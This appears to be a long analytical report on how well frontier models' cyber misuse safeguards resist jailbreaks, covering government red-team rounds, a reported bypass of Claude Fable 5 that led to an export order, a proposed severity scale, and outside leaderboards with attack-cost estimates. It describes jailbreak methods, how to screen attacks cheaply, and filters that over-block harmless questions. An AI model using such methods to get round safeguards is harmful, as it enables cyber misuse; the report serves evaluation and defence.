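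AISI found no strong evidence that more capable models resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences. If that is right, OpenAI can't expect each new model to resist attacks better just because it is more capable, and has to keep working on its defences.

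Clymer and colleagues' calculation needs a measure like expert hours. But the number of hours depends on who the experts are, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff. The number can also fall quickly when tools improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This technique could replace some of the human hours with computing time.

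The hours also measure only the effort needed to find a jailbreak. If the finder shares it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. A criminal group could easily put in six hours of expert work. The protection the safeguards give therefore depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI notices a jailbreak in use and stops it. OpenAI says it has a rapid-response team, but the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't report how long repairs took.

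By late November 2026, AISI's publications list had no second edition of the trends report and no separate post on GPT-5.6's safeguards. The public accounts of the jailbreaks in every round come from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate them. If AISI published its own record of the attacks, including the hours spent in each round and the versions tested, readers could see whether the repairs were making the next jailbreak harder to find.

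## Claude Fable 5: a reported bypass, an export order and a retest

Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5's safeguards while a US export order kept the model offline, whereas OpenAI repaired GPT-5.6's between rounds of private testing. The Amazon report that prompted the order has not been published, and an outside expert who has read it says it does not describe a bypass.

### The evidence at launch

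On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to partners in Project Glasswing, the restricted programme that began with Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with a two-stage classifier. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When the system blocks a cyber request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

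Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models indicates how much capability the safeguards had to restrict. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If the safeguards work, a member of the public gets roughly Opus 4.8's success rate. On ExploitBench, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic doesn't report how much of the work the model had done by then.

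Anthropic's most prominent claim about attacks, made in the launch announcement, was that an external bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. This is weaker evidence about Fable 5 than it sounds because, according to the system card, participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The hours are also an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts, which works out at about 36 seconds each. A smaller private bounty did use Fable 5.

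These were the main results at launch:

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns a run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
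| Trajectory Labs, a private firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks |

Bounty participants faced two restrictions that real attackers wouldn't. They couldn't use the model's programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated red-teamer could rewind, and it had a 5% success rate. Anthropic doesn't regard that rate as a sign of serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had defensive uses.

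AISI came closest to a universal jailbreak. Within a few hours, its testers found a technique that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had extended the technique to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself, and it sometimes got the model to complete several malicious steps. The technique did not reliably produce a complete long attack, and AISI was still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

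Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand top experts for several days. Single answers came within hours, but AISI had not reliably got complete attacks by launch, so whether the safeguards met that expectation depends on what counts as a failure. AISI also warned against using the hours it took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to long tasks. The six hours AISI needed for GPT-5.5 therefore don't show which company's safeguards were stronger.

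The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how the term is defined. The launch announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. The system card defines it as one that unblocks "most or all" cyber tasks. A technique that unblocked a third of those tasks would be very useful to a criminal but would not count as universal under either definition.

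### Amazon's report and the order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, were testing Fable 5 in the week of its launch when they found what they described as a jailbreak, and they told Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber skills of all frontier models.

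The accounts of the next day conflict. In a post on X that Nolan reported at the time, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that senior officials spent about a day trying to get Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. But Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, and offered no details of the threat.

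It is also unclear whether Amodei refused to repair the safeguards or only to take the model down. NDTV and Axios describe officials pressing for a takedown. A model can be switched off within ninety minutes, but that is hardly enough time to train and test a new classifier. Anthropic later repaired the safeguards, so "declined to fix it" may be an unfair summary of that afternoon.

The Commerce Department sent the order shortly after 5 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

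### Written, spoken and unpublished

Anthropic complained that evening that the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a bypass. The company had reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, but it could not be certain.

The government may have relied on more than a phone call. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. An NSA review would be a serious technical check, but the only public evidence for it is press reports, which don't describe its method or results.

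The most detailed public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems when asked directly, but it did help repair the code. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts for testing the repairs.

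Moussouris concludes that this was ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass". The Miami Herald, however, reported that she had described the technique to another newspaper as a way to get around Fable's guardrails and reach the underlying model's broader capabilities. Her own article is better evidence of what she thinks, but nobody else can check her reading of the paper without seeing it.

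Anthropic's later account differs from Moussouris's in one respect. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, while she mentions only test scripts. Both descriptions could fit the same code, because one way to test a repair is to try to exploit the flaw again.

This is how the evidence stood after Anthropic restored the models:

| Evidence | What the public can read |
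|---|---|
| Amazon's report | Descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| The government's technical case to Anthropic | Anthropic's statement that it was verbal |
| The NSA's review | Press reports that it took place |
| Anthropic's tests of other models | The models' names and a summary of the results |
| The US government's test of the safeguards | One sentence by Anthropic |

More than forty security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). Moussouris says her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of what many security professionals thought of the policy, but it adds little evidence about the researchers' findings.

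### What weaker models can show

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. On 12 June it said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. By 30 June it had found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the single exploit demonstration.

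The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon's researchers also saw this behaviour in every frontier model they tested, including Amazon's own. If so, Amazon, which raised the alarm, had evidence that the problem wasn't specific to Fable 5. That would fit Jassy's remark about all frontier models.

These comparisons are strong evidence about added capability. An attacker who wanted these particular results could have got them from a model already on sale, or from an open-weight model that no export order could recall. Fortune (2026) reports that the officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

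The comparisons with weaker models are much poorer evidence about the safeguard. Amazon's researchers worked with known and planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so the bypass gained them almost nothing. But this doesn't show that the safeguard would have stopped the same technique from releasing the skills that only a Mythos-class model has, which is what matters for Fable 5.

Authorised testers could check whether the reported technique exposes Mythos-level capability in Fable 5. They would take flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, and test whether Fable 5 finds more of them with the technique than Opus 4.8 does. If it didn't, the safeguard would have protected the model's dangerous capabilities even though it let something through. Anthropic wrote that the technique had not exposed any unique Mythos-level capability, but it has not published a test like this.

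Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that the classifier let through work that the company never meant to block and would ideally allow everyone to do. Its published rules for Fable 5's classifiers treat the repair of simple or already identified flaws as benign, and they treat the discovery of flaws that other models can find as low-risk.

Two facts count against this reading. First, Fable 5 had refused to review the same code when the researchers asked directly, so the system's response depended on the request and not just the code. Second, Anthropic writes in the same rules that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, yet it also reports that Fable 5 produced exploit code once in Amazon's tests. The demonstration was evidently easy, since Haiku 4.5 could produce it too, but the classifiers should still have stopped this kind of output, even though eight other models could write it.

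The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Amazon's results did not make attackers more dangerous. It also gives the government some reason to doubt that the safeguard behaved as designed, but it does not show that this doubt justified withdrawing the model from everyone. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. That was probably not much of an exaggeration, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in both OpenAI models discussed above.

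### The safety margin

Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case, meaning that the results fell inside the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. A jailbreak that moves the boundary a little lets through harmless requests from this margin before any dangerous ones.

The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions ran without any switch to Opus 4.8. That figure covers all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about security, so people who work in security presumably run into the margin far more often.

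Anthropic uses the margin to distinguish three kinds of bypass:

- **Minor:** the classifier fails to block a request, but the result is still in the margin or, sometimes, ambiguous.
- **Narrow and harmful:** the technique releases one specific kind of harmful help.
- **Universal:** the technique releases a whole class of harmful help.

On 30 June Anthropic put all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the minor category. That is plausible for Amazon's, apart from the exploit code. It is harder to reconcile with AISI's results in Anthropic's system card, where the technique sometimes got the model to complete several steps that AISI called malicious. Perhaps Anthropic judged those steps too easy to add any danger, but it doesn't explain how it classified the jailbreaks.

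A bypass can also change category as people work on it. AISI's technique worked for single answers at first and for multi-step attacks about two days later. Amazon's researchers had at most two days between the launch and Jassy's call, so their report may understate what their technique could do. Anthropic, Amazon and the government then reviewed the evidence for two weeks, which was long enough to test whether the technique could do more, but they haven't published what they tried.

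### Scoring the bypass

The government and Anthropic had argued over how serious the bypass was without an agreed way to measure it. When the export order ended, Anthropic proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale would rate jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

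Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks or targets it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

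Anthropic's posts give no official score for Amazon's bypass. The public facts suggest something like this:

| Criterion | Public facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models reproduced the reported results | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, mostly for one kind of task | Low, but above zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | The request was simple, but people had to do several steps by hand | Low to middling |
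| Discoverability | News outlets described it within days | Full |

Under the draft, a zero for capability gain means the bypass gets CJS-0, whatever its other three scores are. The rating therefore depends entirely on Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. If assessors gave even one point for capability gain, for example after a test on harder flaws, the other criteria would also count, and the full score for discoverability would raise the total.

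Discoverability would have been hard to score on 11 June. Amazon had kept the technique confidential, which suggests a score of zero, but the draft also gives a full score to any technique so easy to find that it is effectively public. The full score makes more sense, because an attacker who can easily find a technique doesn't need Amazon to reveal it.

The emphasis on capability gain is sensible because it stops a company or a government from treating every odd answer as an emergency. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

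The score is therefore also a poor measure of whether a safeguard works. As rival models improve, the same classifier flaw gets a lower score even though the developer hasn't fixed it. A harm rating would be more useful alongside a separate finding on whether the safeguard worked. If both had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could have agreed that the reported results were harmless while still disagreeing about the classifier.

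It also matters who does the scoring. Anthropic published its draft just after a dispute in which it had relied on capability gain, and the companies helping to write the draft sell AI models. They have good technical reasons to want a common scale, but a developer that scores its own jailbreaks also chooses which weaker models to compare and which tasks to try. An outsider would need the technique and the test cases to repeat the comparison. The draft lets assessors use their discretion to raise a score but not to lower one, which slightly limits the temptation to score too low.

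### The repair and the retest

Anthropic worked with the government during the suspension to train the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tried. To be 95% confident that a classifier stops more than 99% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts, all blocked, and more if any get through. Anthropic can easily run that many, so the figure is probably sound for the attempts it made, but readers can't tell how varied those attempts were.

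For these flaws, the repair changes little. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request, the user can still get the result that led to the export order. The repair has a real security benefit only if the old gap would also have let users get help that Opus 4.8 couldn't give.

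The repair causes extra false alarms, though Anthropic doesn't give the rate before or after it. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes. The 99% figure shows she was wrong if she meant that Anthropic couldn't block the behaviour at all, but the extra false alarms support her main point.

The government's retest is even harder to assess, because the only public account of it appears to be one sentence from Anthropic. Anthropic writes that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The sentence leaves out the number of attempts, the time spent, the level of access, the pass mark and whether CAISI looked for new bypasses or only repeated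 Amazon's.

The sentence is also an odd justification for the repair, because CAISI's praise covers the old safeguards too. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had restricted the model because of a hole in those safeguards. Both judgements can be right, since strong safeguards can still have a hole. But if CAISI already considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, its praise doesn't show how much the new ones added.

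The end of the order also does not show that Fable 5 had passed a defined test. While the models were offline, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that one option was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though this might be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might simply be a change of attitude, so that everyone felt "safe, secure and happy". On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It is not publicly known how much these promises influenced the decision and how much the repair did.

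### Since July

Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. Both steps should help it learn of the next bypass before government officials do. In late November, Anthropic still described the severity framework on its page as an early draft.

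In the system card for Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, Anthropic says that the safeguards aim to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before but now allow some discovery of flaws in source code. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had refused to review code for security problems, and the government treated a way around that refusal as a threat to national security. At least some of this work needs no bypass on Fable 5.1. The change fits Anthropic's view that finding ordinary flaws mostly helps defenders, but it also makes a test of Fable 5's classifiers out of date for Fable 5.1.

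AISI did not get to test Fable 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had made more progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 than any other tester named in the launch evidence. If AISI finds one in the new model, Anthropic will have to repair the safeguards while the public, including any attackers, is using it.

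## The FAR.AI leaderboard: tests without inside access

AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Once the model is on sale, anyone with an account and some money can attack its safeguards. In summer 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies and ranked the results. Its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that none of the attacks broke the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Breaking the safeguards on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro or SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300.

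Testing with ordinary access has advantages. Outsiders attack the product that the public uses, so they avoid the mismatch between tested and released versions that weakened the evidence on GPT-5.5. They can also test rival companies' models in the same way, and no developer decides which results to publish. FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had restored the model with its new classifier, so the result covers the repaired safeguards.

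But ordinary users see only an answer, a refusal or an error message. They can't read the safeguard policies, often can't tell which layer stopped them, and can't switch the safeguards off to see what the model can do without them.

### 1,500 attacks on 360 requests

FAR.AI wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a harmful aim openly. The rest, which outside experts reviewed, leave the aim unstated but ask for technical detail with little legitimate use.

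The attacks combine elements of known jailbreaks. A program picked 1,000 at random from hundreds of millions of possible combinations, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up. FAR.AI fixed them all in advance, so none adapted to a model's responses.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested attacks in three rounds. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. FAR.AI tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and called an attack a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75% of them. A universal cyber jailbreak therefore has to work on at least 54 of the 72 cyber requests, but it doesn't have to work on requests in other domains.

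That definition is more exact than Anthropic's "most or all" cyber tasks, but FAR.AI's tasks are easier to state and judge. FAR.AI asked the models questions in a chat and scored their written answers. It didn't have them run code or carry out multi-step attacks, the uses that would help an intruder most.

### How far to trust the grader

People could not read several hundred thousand answers, so FAR.AI used a small OpenAI model to score each answer on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks. Checking only for refusals no longer works, because newer models often reply politely but leave out the dangerous part.

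Five of FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader, which agreed with them on 89%. It called 2.3% of harmless answers jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. It did better in cyber, with no false alarms in 92 harmless answers and 5 misses in 44 harmful ones. These figures include a second look at the cases where the grader and humans had disagreed, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. Nobody rechecked the cases where they agreed, so the figures may slightly overstate the grader's accuracy.

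The grader's misses make the 75% threshold harder to reach. If the grader overlooks 11% of successful cyber answers, an attack has to work about 85% of the time to score 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even an attack that always worked would be expected to score only 67% and fail. FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. The grader's misses could explain part of that result, though Gemini and Grok also seem to have strong biology filters, since they blocked most of those requests before the model answered.

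FAR.AI also couldn't measure how often its grader misses a real jailbreak on a well-defended model, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the two models that passed. The hand-labelled answers came from slightly older models, and the 200 from Anthropic and OpenAI models contained no real jailbreaks.

### What broke

These are the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found across all five domains, with its average spending per jailbreak:

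| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – |

FAR.AI judges an attack separately in each domain, so one attack can presumably count several times. The red-teamer's experience still made a large difference. Per attack, the red-teamer's set produced about 12 times as many jailbreaks of Grok as the random set, and about 26 times as many of Gemini.

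*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates one result. It says the $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every domain, but FAR.AI's detailed results include no universal jailbreak of Grok in biology.

The results below are for cyber only. A request counts as answered without an attack if the model gave real help in at least one of ten plain attempts.

| Model | Plain cyber requests blocked before the model answered | Answered without an attack | Estimated cost of finding one universal cyber jailbreak |
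|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0 of 72 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 1 of 72 | none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0 of 72 | $581 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 3 of 72 | $206 |

Gemini would have looked at least as safe as Sol in a simple refusal test, because it gave no help on any cyber request when asked plainly. Under attack, it did worse than Sol. The first column suggests that this is because Anthropic and OpenAI had an outer layer that stopped most cyber requests before the model dealt with them, while Gemini and Grok showed no sign of one for cyber and relied on the model's own refusals. FAR.AI says every weakness it found involves a known class of attack that other developers already defend against.

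### Two prices for the same jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline figure for Grok in cyber is $24, not $206. The two figures measure different things. The $24 is an average, the money spent on Grok's cyber tests divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker doesn't need dozens of jailbreaks, but has to pay to find and confirm the first one.

The $206 estimates that. It assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on 103 requests in all. (A sample of 103 is usually enough to recognise an attack that works 85% of the time as better than one that works 75% of the time.) Roughly,

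cost ≈ price per request × candidates tried × requests per candidate

FAR.AI then raises the estimate if the successful attacks are similar, because ten variants of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

Cyber was Grok's weakest domain by the average, but by the second estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, and chemistry was the cheapest at $102. Many of the cyber jailbreaks were probably near-copies. The amounts are trivial by either measure, but they cover only the fees for using the model, not the work of building FAR.AI's tools or any accounts an attacker would lose. FAR.AI treats them as a way to compare models, not as a market price.

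### Zero successes in a thousand

Finding nothing is harder to interpret than finding 63 jailbreaks. None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, but the share of such attacks that would work could be slightly above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a proportion, has this upper end when there are no successes in n attempts:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

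For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, so the upper limit is 3.84 / 1,003.84, or about 0.38%. The data are compatible with any rate from zero to about four working attacks per thousand.

This bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same collection of combinations, and tested and graded in the same way. If the collection held 100 million combinations, a bound of 0.38% would still allow up to 380,000 working jailbreaks. The bound doesn't cover the 500 expert attacks, because they were not a random sample. Their failure is probably the more impressive result, though, given how well they worked on Grok and Gemini.

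The leaderboard also doesn't measure resistance to attacks outside its collection, especially those that adapt to the target. An attacker can use each refusal to improve the next attempt, so the attempts are no longer random draws. FAR.AI left such attacks out because searching afresh against each model is expensive. Cisco (2026) tested 15 models against attackers who could send only one message and attackers who could keep trying. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% in the first test and from 8% to 88% in the second, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. Cisco suggests manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

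### Where the $14,200 comes from

FAR.AI estimates that if Fable 5 or Sol has a universal jailbreak of this kind, finding it would cost more than $14,200. With no successes, the formula above would give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI uses the highest number of successes plausibly consistent with its result, which is three in a thousand by a common rule of thumb. (This one-sided limit of 0.30% is a little below the two-sided Wilson limit of 0.38%.) If three attacks in a thousand work, an attacker has to try about 333 on average. At 103 requests each, that makes about 34,000 requests, and multiplying by the price of a request gives the bound.

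A bound calculated this way rises with the amount of testing as well as with the model's strength. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 attacks without success, it could have reported a bound about ten times as high for the same safeguards. Fable 5 and Sol have the same bound because no attack succeeded against either, which doesn't show that they are equally strong.

The $14,200 bound may be too high. FAR.AI gives the same figure whether an attacker screens candidates on eight requests or runs the full test on every candidate. For Gemini in cyber, screening cuts the estimate from about $6,200 to $581. The bound therefore seems to take little account of the savings from screening, and an attacker who screens might be able to try the same attacks for much less.

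This also affects the headline claim that the models differ more than a hundredfold. The claim is fair when comparing $58 with $14,200, but the data don't establish a hundredfold difference in cyber. With screening, the bound in cyber is about 69 times Grok's cost and 24 times Gemini's. Without screening, it is 15 times Grok's and little more than twice Gemini's. The real differences could be far larger, since nobody has found the cost of breaking Fable 5 or Sol this way.

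Nor would $14,200 stop a serious criminal group. Even the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have nearly $30,000.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass and fail

The UK institute's testers found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round before launch, often within hours. FAR.AI found none in Sol a few days after the general release, which does not necessarily contradict the institute's results.

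AISI's testers could use their inside access to revise each attack as they went. FAR.AI sent 1,500 attacks prepared beforehand from familiar parts, which are the attacks a developer is most likely to have trained against. If these attacks fail, that is a good sign for the model's safeguards, but testers with inside access may still break them quickly.

OpenAI had also changed the safeguards between AISI's rounds, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. That can't be the whole explanation, because AISI kept succeeding after earlier repairs.

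FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, thinks the two models can be broken. According to the notes to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If that estimate is for people without inside access, comparing it with the hours AISI took gives some idea of how much that access helps, but only a rough one because the teams and the jailbreaks were different.

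### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking, which sets out the attacks a frontier model should withstand. The standard is based on defences that at least some developers already use, so a company that fails can't claim that it is impossible to meet. The first version covers only attacks specified in advance.

A model that fails the standard has weaker safeguards than the best of its competitors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that a pass is "not a certificate of safety", so a model that passes may still be insecure. This makes the test most useful for catching bad safeguards. A government buying AI could reasonably reject any model that fails, as FAR.AI proposes, but couldn't safely approve a model just because it passed.

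Few of the written standards discussed earlier include a numerical threshold for developers to meet. FAR.AI's standard sets the same threshold for every developer, and outsiders can check whether a developer meets it without asking permission. Repeating the exact test, however, requires the attacks, which FAR.AI removed from the public report. Government bodies, developers and established security researchers can request the full version, which the companies saw before publication.

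The standard counts only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. Fable 5 correctly blocked all 360 plain requests before the model answered, but its filters also catch innocent questions. Gleave says he asked it how sake is fermented, and it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model. A buyer would want to know both how well a model refuses harmful requests and how well it answers harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores both and includes a test of whether refusals survive common attacks.

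Outside tests also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's first results cover models from July, and several developers have since released stronger ones. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, has newer results for chemical misuse, where a single attack attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. These scores can't replace cyber results, because a model's safeguards can hold in one field and fail in another, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's did in biology and cyber in the same test.

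Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find a bypass lack a safe and reliable way to tell the companies. Gleave says in the interview that one developer dismissed a serious universal jailbreak as "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of result as its most urgent class of problem.

### Scale AI's 1,849 prompts

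FAR.AI left downloadable models out of its first ranking. In September 2026, Scale AI ran a comparison of six models that included at least one downloadable model. Oathout and colleagues report that people wrote 1,849 single-message prompts for the comparison, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model judged the responses and marked a violation if a response was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

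The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. With this many prompts, the 44% is accurate to within about two percentage points, so chance explains very little of the difference. A rate under 1% still allows up to 18 successful prompts, and an attacker needs only one that suits their purpose.

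Scale's figure is the percentage of individual prompts that get a harmful answer, whereas FAR.AI looked for a single attack that works on most of a domain. A model could do well on Scale's measure and badly on FAR.AI's if a few attacks work on it almost every time.

For its full red-team exercises, Scale uses a more detailed method with two separate scores. Graders first rate the request without seeing the response, because the same request looks innocent next to a harmless response and malicious next to a dangerous one. They then rate how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives working code only has to find a target, but one who receives an explanation also has to write the code.

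The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. If a model produces a working scanner, for example, the finding is medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim. A single refusal rate would count both cases the same way. Graders also score each conversation as a whole, so three harmless-looking fragments that together make a tool count as the tool.

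The 44% and 16% figures come from the simpler yes-or-no judgement on single messages, which doesn't measure how severe the violations were. A 15% violation rate made up of general explanations could be less worrying than a 1% rate made up of working malware.

### When a downloadable model will answer

Oathout and colleagues conclude from the 44% that if a frontier model refuses to explain a port scanner, a developer loses help and an attacker looks for it elsewhere.

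Attackers are better placed than the 44% figure suggests, because it describes an open-weight model as released, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that even with the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in place, low-skill attackers got past them 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including cyberattacks. A jailbreak already public for the previous DeepSeek model worked on this one unchanged. Gleave says no leading open-weight model has withstood FAR.AI's testers for more than a few hours.

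FAR.AI argues in its launch statement that the ecosystem is only as secure as the weakest frontier model an attacker can reach. By that argument, the most important models are the ones its first ranking leaves out. Gleave accepts much of this, and expects that the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models if every American developer adopted the best safeguards.

To decide what a harmful answer should contain, FAR.AI collected answers from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A downloadable model had therefore already answered every request in the test in some form, though perhaps not accurately. Fable 5's refusals show that its safeguards hold against these attacks, but not that they kept anything from an attacker who was willing to switch to another model.

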